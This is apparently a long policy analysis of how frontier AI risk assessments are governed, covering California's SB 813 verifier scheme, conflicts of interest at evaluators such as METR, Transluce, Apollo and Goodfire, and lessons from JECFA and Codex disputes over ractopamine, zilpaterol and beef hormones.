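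The gain in speed is also doubtful. *Science and Decisions* reported that some major EPA chemical assessments took more than ten years. The assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial chemical linked to cancer, began in the 1980s and was not expected to be final until 2010. The EPA lacked money and trained staff, and experts argued at length over when the data were good enough to replace a default assumption. An AI regulator could easily have both problems, and putting assessors and decision-makers in the same agency would not solve either.

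#### Licensed private bodies

The second version would have the state license private organisations to set standards for AI models and check whether developers meet them. California's SB 813 proposed this. Under the bill's January 2026 text, a state commission would have designated "independent verification organizations". According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations would have certified models that met requirements "prescribed by" the organisations themselves, and withdrawn certification from models that stopped meeting them. The commission would have judged only whether each organisation's plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk.

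Private verifiers are attractive because they can replace an outdated test in weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, called the verifiers "dynamic institutions" and contrasted them with static regulation. It cited the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, as a successful precedent. That precedent is awkward for the bill because American accounting keeps rule-writing separate from checking, with audits done by other firms.

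The conflict comes from letting developers choose their verifier. Suppose one verifier requires three months of testing against skilled attackers and another requires two weeks against amateurs. A developer in a hurry will go to the second, and the first will lose business until it relaxes its requirements. A strict commission could prevent this by rejecting weak plans, but it would then set much of the standard itself, and the arrangement would lose some of its speed.

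The bill also had an unusual mix of opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill lacked clear incentives and sufficient safeguards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers, and no longer mentions certificates or a commission. An applicant still proposes its own tests and methods, but the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Developers do not have to take part. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

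The legal benefit of taking part has also shrunk. The law firm Pillsbury thought the original bill might give certified developers a defence in court. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from doing audits that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-specific regime could add to a patchwork of rules. California has therefore adopted licensed assessors, at least on paper, but dropped the idea of letting them certify models against their own requirements.

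European experience suggests what can happen when private bodies have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the European Commission's draft rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. The draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Standards bodies would have decided much of what that meant, and most companies would have certified themselves.

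The Commission had already used the same phrase for medical devices, and had insisted that it ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certified devices complained that they no longer knew when companies could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. When the public authority declined to make the value judgement, companies made it privately, and it no longer appeared in the regulator's files.

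#### Developers, with outsiders in support

In the third version, developers keep both jobs and invite outsiders to help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, makes the case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which says that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety processes. Outsiders can check or repeat the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

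The arguments from speed and knowledge are strongest for this version. The developer's staff know how they trained the model, which earlier versions behaved strangely and which tests are unreliable. They can test a model while it is still in training and repair a fault the same day. The company does not have to give outsiders its secrets or a copy of the model. The Forum also found that in 2025 few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that no technical standards existed to make their results comparable.

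The conflict is the clearest of the three, because the company that loses money from a delay controls both the outsiders' access and the release. The Forum recommends giving outsiders "only the minimum information necessary", which is sensible for security but limits what they can discover.

The Forum's own report weakens the claim that developers know best. It says that outsiders who repeat a test often find subtle but important problems, such as unrecognised biases in the scoring method. The report also says that biosecurity specialists can notice dangers AI researchers would miss, and that companies may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. Outsiders often know more than developers about viruses, power grids and the attackers who might use a model, even though developers know the model itself best.

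More importantly, all of this knowledge belongs to risk assessment. It is a good reason to have developers supply and explain evidence, as food companies do for JECFA, but it does not make them better judges of whether a better product is worth a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing an epidemic. They would also collect most of the revenue while other people carried most of the risk. The shortage of qualified outsiders is a more serious argument, and for now it justifies letting developers run many of the tests. But a legislature could set the acceptable level of risk with expert advice and without employing any testers, so the shortage is no reason to leave that decision to developers.

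## Whether assessors may depend on the developers they assess

Even if developers no longer decided how much risk is acceptable, assessors could still depend on them for funding and access, because developers have most of the money and all of the unreleased models. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators and developers agree that nobody should pay for a favourable result, but they disagree about whether an evaluator may accept a fee, a donation from a developer's employee, or free use of the models.

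### Refusing developers' money

METR has the strictest rule on cash. According to its website, METR "has not accepted funding from AI companies" and cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It used to be open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR relies mostly on funding from foundations and individual donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the EU's AI Office.

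However, METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. METR therefore receives developers' main product for free, although its rule excludes their cash.

The refusal makes METR's reports easier to trust, because a reader needn't wonder whether METR softened a finding to win its next contract. It also makes fundraising harder for an organisation that has to compete with very rich companies for researchers.

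### Taking the money and disclosing it

Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, may accept money from developers, "including in exchange for evaluation services or products". The policy requires it to disclose which evaluations a developer paid for and what share of its revenue comes from developers and their employees.

Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. In 2025 it received no money from developers themselves, but 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of this money was donated, and Transluce could spend it as it liked.

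The policy also sets some firm limits:

- No funder may control what Transluce publishes or forbid it to study a subject.
- Transluce as an organisation may not own shares in a developer.
- Nobody may evaluate a developer's systems while working for that developer or holding a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant.
- Reports must disclose relevant funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

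Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally wants the parties it works for to pay "fair market value", at least until the field has a better way of funding evaluations. It refuses work where "compensation is contingent upon the outcome" and, apart from its contracts, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

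OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline it, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Apollo's position is more defensible than it may sound. Companies pay accountants to audit them, and an evaluator with steady fees can hire good people without depending on a few rich donors. But a fair price doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the evaluator still wants the client to come back.

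### The evaluators' common standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a common standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It requires an evaluator to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy, and it includes a checklist about the circumstances of each evaluation.

Its most relevant clauses are Section 2.2, which requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and Section 2.4, which requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Section 2.4 mostly requires evaluators to disclose conflicts rather than avoid them.

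METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to a METR progress report (2025). Evaluators have therefore helped write the rules by which others judge their independence, much as developers write their own thresholds. This is probably unavoidable in a new field, but it is a reason to take outside criticism of the rules seriously.

The Forum's letter of September 2026 is stricter in some respects. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and several people who run or work for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators:

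- have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest;
- not belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them;
- have no other significant commercial business with those companies;
- take no "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings".

The letter doesn't forbid fees, so it is compatible with both METR's position and Apollo's. Its rule on other business covers a danger that a rule about fees alone would miss. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that sold monitoring software to a developer would have a similar reason to keep the developer happy.

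The signatories also want funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering report. A contract between one developer and one evaluator can't easily do that, since the developer can decline to renew it.

### A common fund that someone else spends

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a fund, which then chooses and pays the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $60 billion would pay $30 million:

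$60 billion × 0.0005 = $30 million

With the spending figures used in the 2025 plan, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which is roughly what large American companies pay their auditors, according to the plan. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve methods. Assessors who worked with only one developer would have to move on after a set period. The plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

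Having a fund award the contracts would break the link between a particular finding and a particular payment. If an assessor criticised a model, its developer couldn't withhold the assessor's next contract.

The proposal is weaker on who controls the total amount of funding. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to convene the founding contributors and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a developer angry about several harsh reports could pay less the following year. The cut would affect every assessor, so it would be a poor way to punish a particular one, but all of them would notice it. A compulsory levy would solve this, though it would need a law.

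A fund also can't give assessors access to an unreleased model. The developer would still decide who sees it, unless the law took that decision away too.

### Public money and what it cost JECFA

JECFA avoids payments from the companies whose products it assesses by relying on governments, but this leaves it vulnerable to cuts in government funding. According to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice*, JECFA's activities depend mainly on contributions from government agencies, on top of WHO's regular budget. Those contributions fell significantly in 2025.

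JECFA's secretariat cut the October 2025 meeting to one contaminant, arsenic, deferring an evaluation of dioxins and postponing a meeting on veterinary drug residues. WHO was also considering whether to assess fewer additives and hold shorter or less frequent meetings.

Such delays hold up additive standards, because CCFA can't endorse a limit until JECFA has finished its assessment. Donor governments could stop the work just by giving less, even if no food company influenced a toxicologist.

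JECFA is financially independent of food companies, but it depends on public funding from the governments that set food standards through the Codex Commission. These governments also sell food to one another. One that exports peanuts, for example, has an interest in what JECFA finds about the moulds that grow on them.

A public AI assessor could lose its budget after an election, or be pressured by a minister who badly wanted a domestic company to succeed. But a government that cuts an assessor's whole budget does so in public, and governments have many interests besides one company's release date. A fixed levy, collected by law and spent by a public body, would protect an assessor better than yearly donations from governments or philanthropists.

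### The ways in which assessors depend on developers

Money is only one source of dependence, and the different ties call for different remedies.

#### Fees and commissioned tests

The best-known AI case concerns FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the test, which the research organisation Epoch AI created, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and later admitted that it should have been more open. Readers who saw the score needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

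Contract terms can affect an assessor's independence as much as the fee does. In the sample terms OpenAI published in 2025, the assessor, called the "Supplier", needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research. OpenAI says it uses this review to protect confidential information and check facts. Its newer agreement with Apollo is better on this point. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

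#### Donations from employees' wealth

In 2025, Transluce got 32% of its budget from Anthropic's employees. An evaluator with a $10 million budget and the same share of funding from them would lose $3.2 million if they all stopped giving, perhaps enough to pay a third of its staff. The evaluator's managers would know this even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat.

If an assessor's donors work for an AI developer and their wealth is mostly its shares, a report that damaged the developer could also shrink their donations. This is true even if the donors want tough scrutiny of their employer, as many people who work on AI safety inside companies do.

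Transluce's figures may also understate its financial ties to developers. Its policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. A gift from someone who left Anthropic in March and donated in April would not count toward the 32%, even if all of it came from selling Anthropic shares. METR's ban on employees' donations has a similar limit because, as worded, it doesn't cover former employees or outside investors.

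#### Shares

Rules commonly bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can have investors of their own. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

A rival's investment could make an assessor too harsh rather than too lenient, and AEF-1 only partly addresses this risk. If Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. But Section 2.2, which forbids control by the company under evaluation, doesn't cover control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman is right about that gap, and he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

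American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their clinical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

Goodfire may also have had a reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can make models safer, but a standard-setter should treat it as consultancy rather than independent assessment.

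#### Computing credits

An evaluator needs to run the model it is testing, so some free access is no more suspicious than a company sending JECFA a sample of a sweetener. Free tokens for the evaluator's other work are closer to a gift. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR took no payment for its November 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did use free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Without them, METR would have had to find money elsewhere for part of the assessment's running costs.

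Gyges argues that an organisation that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars can't call itself independent. This objection goes too far for tokens spent on testing the donor's model, but it is fair for those METR uses for general research. Evaluators could address it by publishing the market value of the tokens they receive from each developer and what the tokens are used for. Transluce's policy already requires it to disclose such help in the research that benefits.

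#### Future access

An assessor that accepts no payment from a developer still depends on it for future access. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is unpaid, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The two organisations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Transluce hasn't finalised the details, so it will write its report on the pilot while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the fuller assessment.

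OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but the arrangement lets OpenAI help choose its own assessors.

Transluce has negotiated some protection. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes refusing access embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't oblige the company to invite Transluce back.

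The need for access can also affect who controls the text of an assessment. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic "had the opportunity to review and edit the text" before METR approved the final version. Later that month, the Forum's letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control. For the November assessment, METR describes narrower rights for Anthropic, which could redact non-public information.

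#### Past and prospective jobs

AEF-1's checklist asks whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a company, have recently consulted for it or hope to join it. Scientific journals generally ask about earlier ties too. *PNAS*, for instance, considers interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

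He gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His earlier job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

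None of these cases shows that anyone changed a finding. In the first, METR's "No" was accurate, and readers could learn about the job talks from the disclosure section of METR's own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1's general rule on disclosing potential conflicts also seems to cover a possible job, although the checklist has no question about it.

Disclosure was still a weak remedy here. Someone who hopes Anthropic will hire them has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, and a reader can't tell from a disclosure whether that affected the report. Replacing the evaluator would have solved the problem. Transluce's minimum rule has the same gap as the checklist. It automatically removes people who work for a developer but not people who are negotiating to do so, though they must report potential conflicts. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded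 assessments, so at least one developer recognises that disclosure may not be enough.

#### Friends, partners and shared offices

METR has admitted that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". In the same passage, which Gyges quotes, it says it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR's admission confirms the friendships and the shared building, but not the closer relationships that the comparison suggests. Gyges also makes the useful suggestion that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results. This would be awkward for the staff, but it would replace rumours with an outsider's findings.

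Formal rules cover this kind of tie badly. Transluce's recusal rule covers money held by a spouse or dependant, but not by a brother, a close friend or a former flatmate. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about AEF-1. An evaluator can keep people off assessments of their friends' teams, even though it can't ban friendships in a field where people move between the same few employers.

### The argument that the whole network is compromised

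Some critics think that fixing individual conflicts of interest would leave the underlying problem in place. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman writes that "Billionaires invest in AI companies, and they fund charities", that the charities create evaluators, and that people move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

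He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the AI standards group Guidelight. Hedley had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, which is also a source of METR's pooled donations.

Gyges traces similar ties between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR separated. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

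Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood that the $10 million would end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. Neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters, though the list isn't complete. It is safer to conclude that METR's rules exclude money from developers and their employees, but not money that originally came from people who own part of a developer.

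METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict of interest, and then to consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote this test for the staff working on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman also applies it to METR's donors. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that created the evaluators of oil companies. Most people would probably be suspicious, even if every evaluator were honest.

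It is less clear from the comparison which way the bias would run. Oil investors have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of oil, but many AI donors give because they think the technology could be catastrophic. An evaluator who depends on them might be too gentle with Anthropic, or too ready to find signs of catastrophe. Either bias would be bad for a standard-setter. Adding donors with quite different interests would help with both, as would public money.

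#### METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic

METR does not seem afraid to criticise Anthropic in its published reviews. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's reasoning about the risks of automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

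METR disagreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews are evidence against Gyges's claim that METR was never meaningfully independent. They don't disprove it, because nobody can see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make, and METR's most reassuring conclusion was also the one that mattered most to Anthropic.

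Readers can't fully check that conclusion either. For its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR reported that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders had to trust its reading of that evidence.

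Conflicts of interest matter more for embedded evaluators than for researchers who publish all of their data. A rival can expose a biased result in a company-funded study if anyone can repeat it, but when only six people have seen the evidence, their independence is a large part of the reason to trust the finding.

### How far the shortage of experts is an excuse

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that stricter rules would leave nobody to do the work, because the field is small and much of the expertise is inside the companies. OpenAI gives an example from 2025, when it wanted to know whether criminals could retrain its downloadable models to be dangerous. Few people outside the major developers had the equipment and skills to run the experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. It changed the final experiments on their advice.

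Assessment teams can be small. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on the November assessment amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Removing one evaluator because of job talks could have left METR without a large part of its team.

There is good reason to let evaluators hire former employees of developers. A person who helped to train a model knows where problems tend to go unnoticed, and a blanket ban would exclude many of the best candidates. Evaluators could instead disclose the jobs their staff have held in the past four years, as *PNAS* asks its authors to do, and not let staff assess systems they helped to build.

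The shortage of experts is a much weaker reason for allowing job talks during an assessment. An evaluator can ask staff to postpone the talks or leave the project, and can agree with the developer on a waiting period before the developer hires any of its assessors. The shortage doesn't justify donations from developers' employees either, because an evaluator doesn't need their money to benefit from their expertise. If an evaluator can't survive without those donations, a levy or a common fund would be a better answer than a percentage in a disclosure policy.

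Governments can also reduce the shortage by employing more of the experts themselves, as they already employ some of JECFA's members. Those scientists don't need a food company to renew a contract or pay for their research. Britain's AI Security Institute employs a small number of AI experts in the same way.

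## Whether separation has kept science and politics apart in Codex

Food companies don't fund JECFA, but the governments that receive its findings want to export meat and satisfy voters. Disputes over drugs that make farm animals grow faster or give more milk have tested functional separation the most. The United States and several other exporters allow some of these drugs, the European Union bans them, and both sides know that a Codex standard could help decide a trade dispute.

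For veterinary drugs, a separate committee of government delegates does the job that CCFA does for additives. It proposes maximum residue limits, the largest amounts of a drug that may remain in meat or milk. JECFA recommends these limits as well as an ADI.

### Ractopamine

Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle to make them put on muscle instead of fat. JECFA reviewed the toxicology in 2004, including studies in people, and set an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0–1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, which it confirmed in 2006. In 2010 it looked at new measurements from Chinese pigs and estimated that people would consume about half the ADI.

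China was mainly worried about residues in lung, which many people there eat. JECFA had no earlier data on lung, because governments had asked it only about muscle, liver, kidney and fat. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, reported that JECFA thought lung might need its own limit, but that this did not affect the limits it had already recommended. JECFA's secretary told the Commission that people who eat lung generally eat it in place of other meat, and that the residues therefore did not indicate a health concern.

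The EU had a different scientific objection. In 2009 its food assessor, EFSA, found weaknesses in JECFA's data and concluded that a study of the drug's effects on the human heart could not support an ADI. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation, not the original data. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a reviewer can sometimes tell from a published account that a study is too weak.

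The Commission debated the limits in July 2011, and the University of Reading (2011) reproduces its record. Supporters pointed out that JECFA had reviewed the limits three times, and feared that rejecting them would undermine the committee's work. The US delegation added that no government would have to let its own farmers use the drug. Opponents raised the question of residues in lung, but also said that many countries forbid drugs whose only purpose is to promote growth, and that Codex should consider consumers' concerns. They argued that a standard that neither China nor the EU supported would have little credibility, since together they produced about 70% of the world's pork.

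The United States asked for a vote on adoption. Delegates voted against holding one by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

A year later Ghana asked again. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the delegates voted 92–41 to use secret ballots, 68–64 to proceed to a decision and 69–67 to adopt the limits. Seven members abstained on the last vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one government had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie. Because the ballot was secret, outsiders can't tell which governments had changed their minds since 2011.

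The new standard allows up to 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The EU kept its ban on the drug and on meat from treated animals. It said that China, Russia, India and others would also keep their positions, according to 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*. But in August 2012, about six weeks after the vote, Taiwan announced plans to allow some ractopamine in imported beef, as Alemanno and Capodieci note.

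### Zilpaterol

Zilpaterol is a similar drug for cattle, and the fight over it began before JECFA assessed it. In 2012 the EU and others opposed putting it on JECFA's priority list. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money, because the EU would block consensus on a standard whatever JECFA found. The United States replied that nobody should prejudge a decision before the scientists had finished. FAO's lawyer found no specific rule, but advised that Codex had always listed drugs that met its criteria. The Commission added zilpaterol to the list.

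JECFA found no evidence that zilpaterol hydrochloride residues within its recommended limits would harm consumers. In March 2022 the chair and vice-chairs of the Codex Alimentarius Commission wrote in *Informal Consultations on Zilpaterol Hydrochloride* that "current disagreements relate not to risk assessment, but to risk management". Some opponents of a standard wanted countries to rely on JECFA's assessment instead, while some supporters wanted to go straight from the assessment to a standard without discussing anything else. The chair and vice-chairs criticised both positions because they thought each ignored the work that Codex gives to risk managers.

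That November the limits won 87 votes, enough to reach the fifth of the eight steps. Supporters then tried to skip the second round of comments and adopt the limits at once. The veterinary drugs committee had not recommended this, so the Commission would have had to suspend its own procedure by a two-thirds majority, as its chair explained in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022). Supporters got 84 of the 87 votes they needed, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*.

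The final decision came in November 2023. Leprêtre (2024) reports that members agreed "almost unanimously" that JECFA's review was sound. Thailand and some other members accepted the review but wanted JECFA to cover more of the organs their people eat.

The disagreement was about what to do next. Some developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol at home still wanted a limit so they could check imported meat. The United Arab Emirates intended to ban such imports. Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. Some delegates thought this might avoid a vote, while others feared it would create "second class standards". The Commission left out the footnote and voted 86–51 to move the limits to the last step and 88–49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

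The EU said it would still refuse the meat. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reported that China called the outcome "the second time we witnessed the failure of Codex". Merck, the manufacturer, had suspended sales in the United States and Canada years before, so the commercial stakes in North America were not very large.

### Bovine somatotropin

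Recombinant bovine somatotropin is a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. JECFA gave it an ADI and residue limits of "not specified", which means the margin of safety was wide enough to make a numerical limit unnecessary. It reaffirmed this in the late 1990s and again in 2013.

The Commission has never adopted a standard based on that finding. The draft reached the final step in 1995 and has remained there. In 1997 the Commission asked one of its committees whether "other legitimate factors" should count in the decision, and in 1999 it kept the draft on hold. The Irish Times' *Cattle growth hormone ban likely to continue* predicted that the failure to adopt the standard would make it much easier for the EU to renew its own ban.

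By 2012 the opponents were citing animal health, animal welfare and the risk that treated cows would need more antibiotics, which could help resistant bacteria spread. The United States thought these issues were outside Codex's mandate. The Commission asked JECFA to review the hormone again, and this time JECFA also considered the antibiotics used to treat mastitis, an udder infection. It found no evidence of a higher risk to human health.

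After a debate spread over two days in 2015, the Commission recognised JECFA's work as a sound scientific basis but still kept the draft rBST standard at the last step, without a vote on adoption, to allow more time for consensus, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). Brazil and Cuba had asked for a strict deadline because work on the subject had started in 1992, but the Commission did not set one. The Codex secretariat said that it had no guidance on what to do with drafts stuck at this step.

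### The beef hormone dispute at the WTO

The longest fight concerned growth hormones for beef cattle, which the EU has banned since 1988. JECFA had judged three natural hormones safe enough to need no numerical limit and recommended limits for two synthetic ones. In 1995 the Codex Commission adopted standards for all five by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's ban at the WTO.

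The first WTO panel to hear the case treated risk assessment as a purely scientific exercise, separate from the policy decisions of risk management. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, ruled that this distinction had no basis in the text of the SPS Agreement, which mentions "risk assessment" but never "risk management". A government's assessment could therefore cover dangers that nobody can measure in a laboratory, such as farmers giving too much of a hormone and inspectors failing to catch them.

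This matters because JECFA's remit is narrower. Its secretariat told the Commission in 2011 that the committee evaluates residues from drugs that farmers use as recommended, and cannot consider misuse. Whether to assess misuse is partly a policy choice, and it matters even more for AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main risks to assess.

The EU still lost the 1998 case because the Appellate Body required governments to produce relevant evidence, even though it had rejected a strict legal separation. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not specifically assess residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU had not properly assessed the danger of misuse either.

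The ruling also doesn't forbid the Codex arrangement. It interpreted a treaty about what countries may do, whereas functional separation is a rule Codex later wrote for its own work. A country can combine the two jobs and still comply with trade law if an adequate assessment supports its measure.

#### Experts judging their own work

The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose trade sanctions worth $116.8 million a year. The EU then commissioned more research, wrote a new law in 2003 and argued that the sanctions should end. In its new assessment, the EU explicitly criticised JECFA's.

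A second WTO panel asked outside scientists to help it judge the EU's evidence. The EU objected to two of them, who had taken part in JECFA's evaluations of the same hormones. In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing. It found reasonable grounds to doubt the two scientists' impartiality because they would be judging an assessment critical of their own conclusions.

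JECFA's experts could explain how they had reached their conclusions, but they should not have helped to decide whether a critic of those conclusions was right. The problem was not a lack of expertise or integrity.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the new ban but could not itself determine whether the ban was lawful. It also said that a country's chosen level of protection may affect the scope or method of its risk assessment, which is another reason not to treat the two as completely separate. In 2009 the EU agreed, in a compromise with the United States, to import more beef from untreated cattle.

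For AI, the 2008 ruling adds the condition that someone who did not write an assessment would have to hear any challenge to it, whether from a developer who disputed it or a critic who thought it too lenient. Rules about funding would not ensure this. METR, for example, could take no money from developers and still be the wrong body to decide a challenge to its own report.

### Whether the assessments survived the politics

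None of these disputes seems to have made JECFA change a conclusion. Governments that disliked its findings on ractopamine and somatotropin sent them back for review, and JECFA reached the same conclusions. The governments then had to argue over the standard itself, as functional separation is meant to ensure. In a merged body, a delegate who wanted to block ractopamine might have bargained for a lower acceptable daily intake, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell the bargain from a scientific judgement.

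However, a consistent conclusion is not necessarily right. JECFA was reviewing its own earlier work each time, which is close to the problem the Appellate Body identified in 2008. EFSA reviewed ractopamine from outside and disagreed with JECFA, and JECFA's repeated confirmations don't show which of them was right.

The cases also involve pressure mostly from one side. JECFA's findings suited the drugs' makers and the exporting countries, and the governments pressing it to reconsider were mainly those that wanted to keep the drugs out. The cases don't show how JECFA would respond if it found a valuable export drug dangerous and exporters demanded another review.

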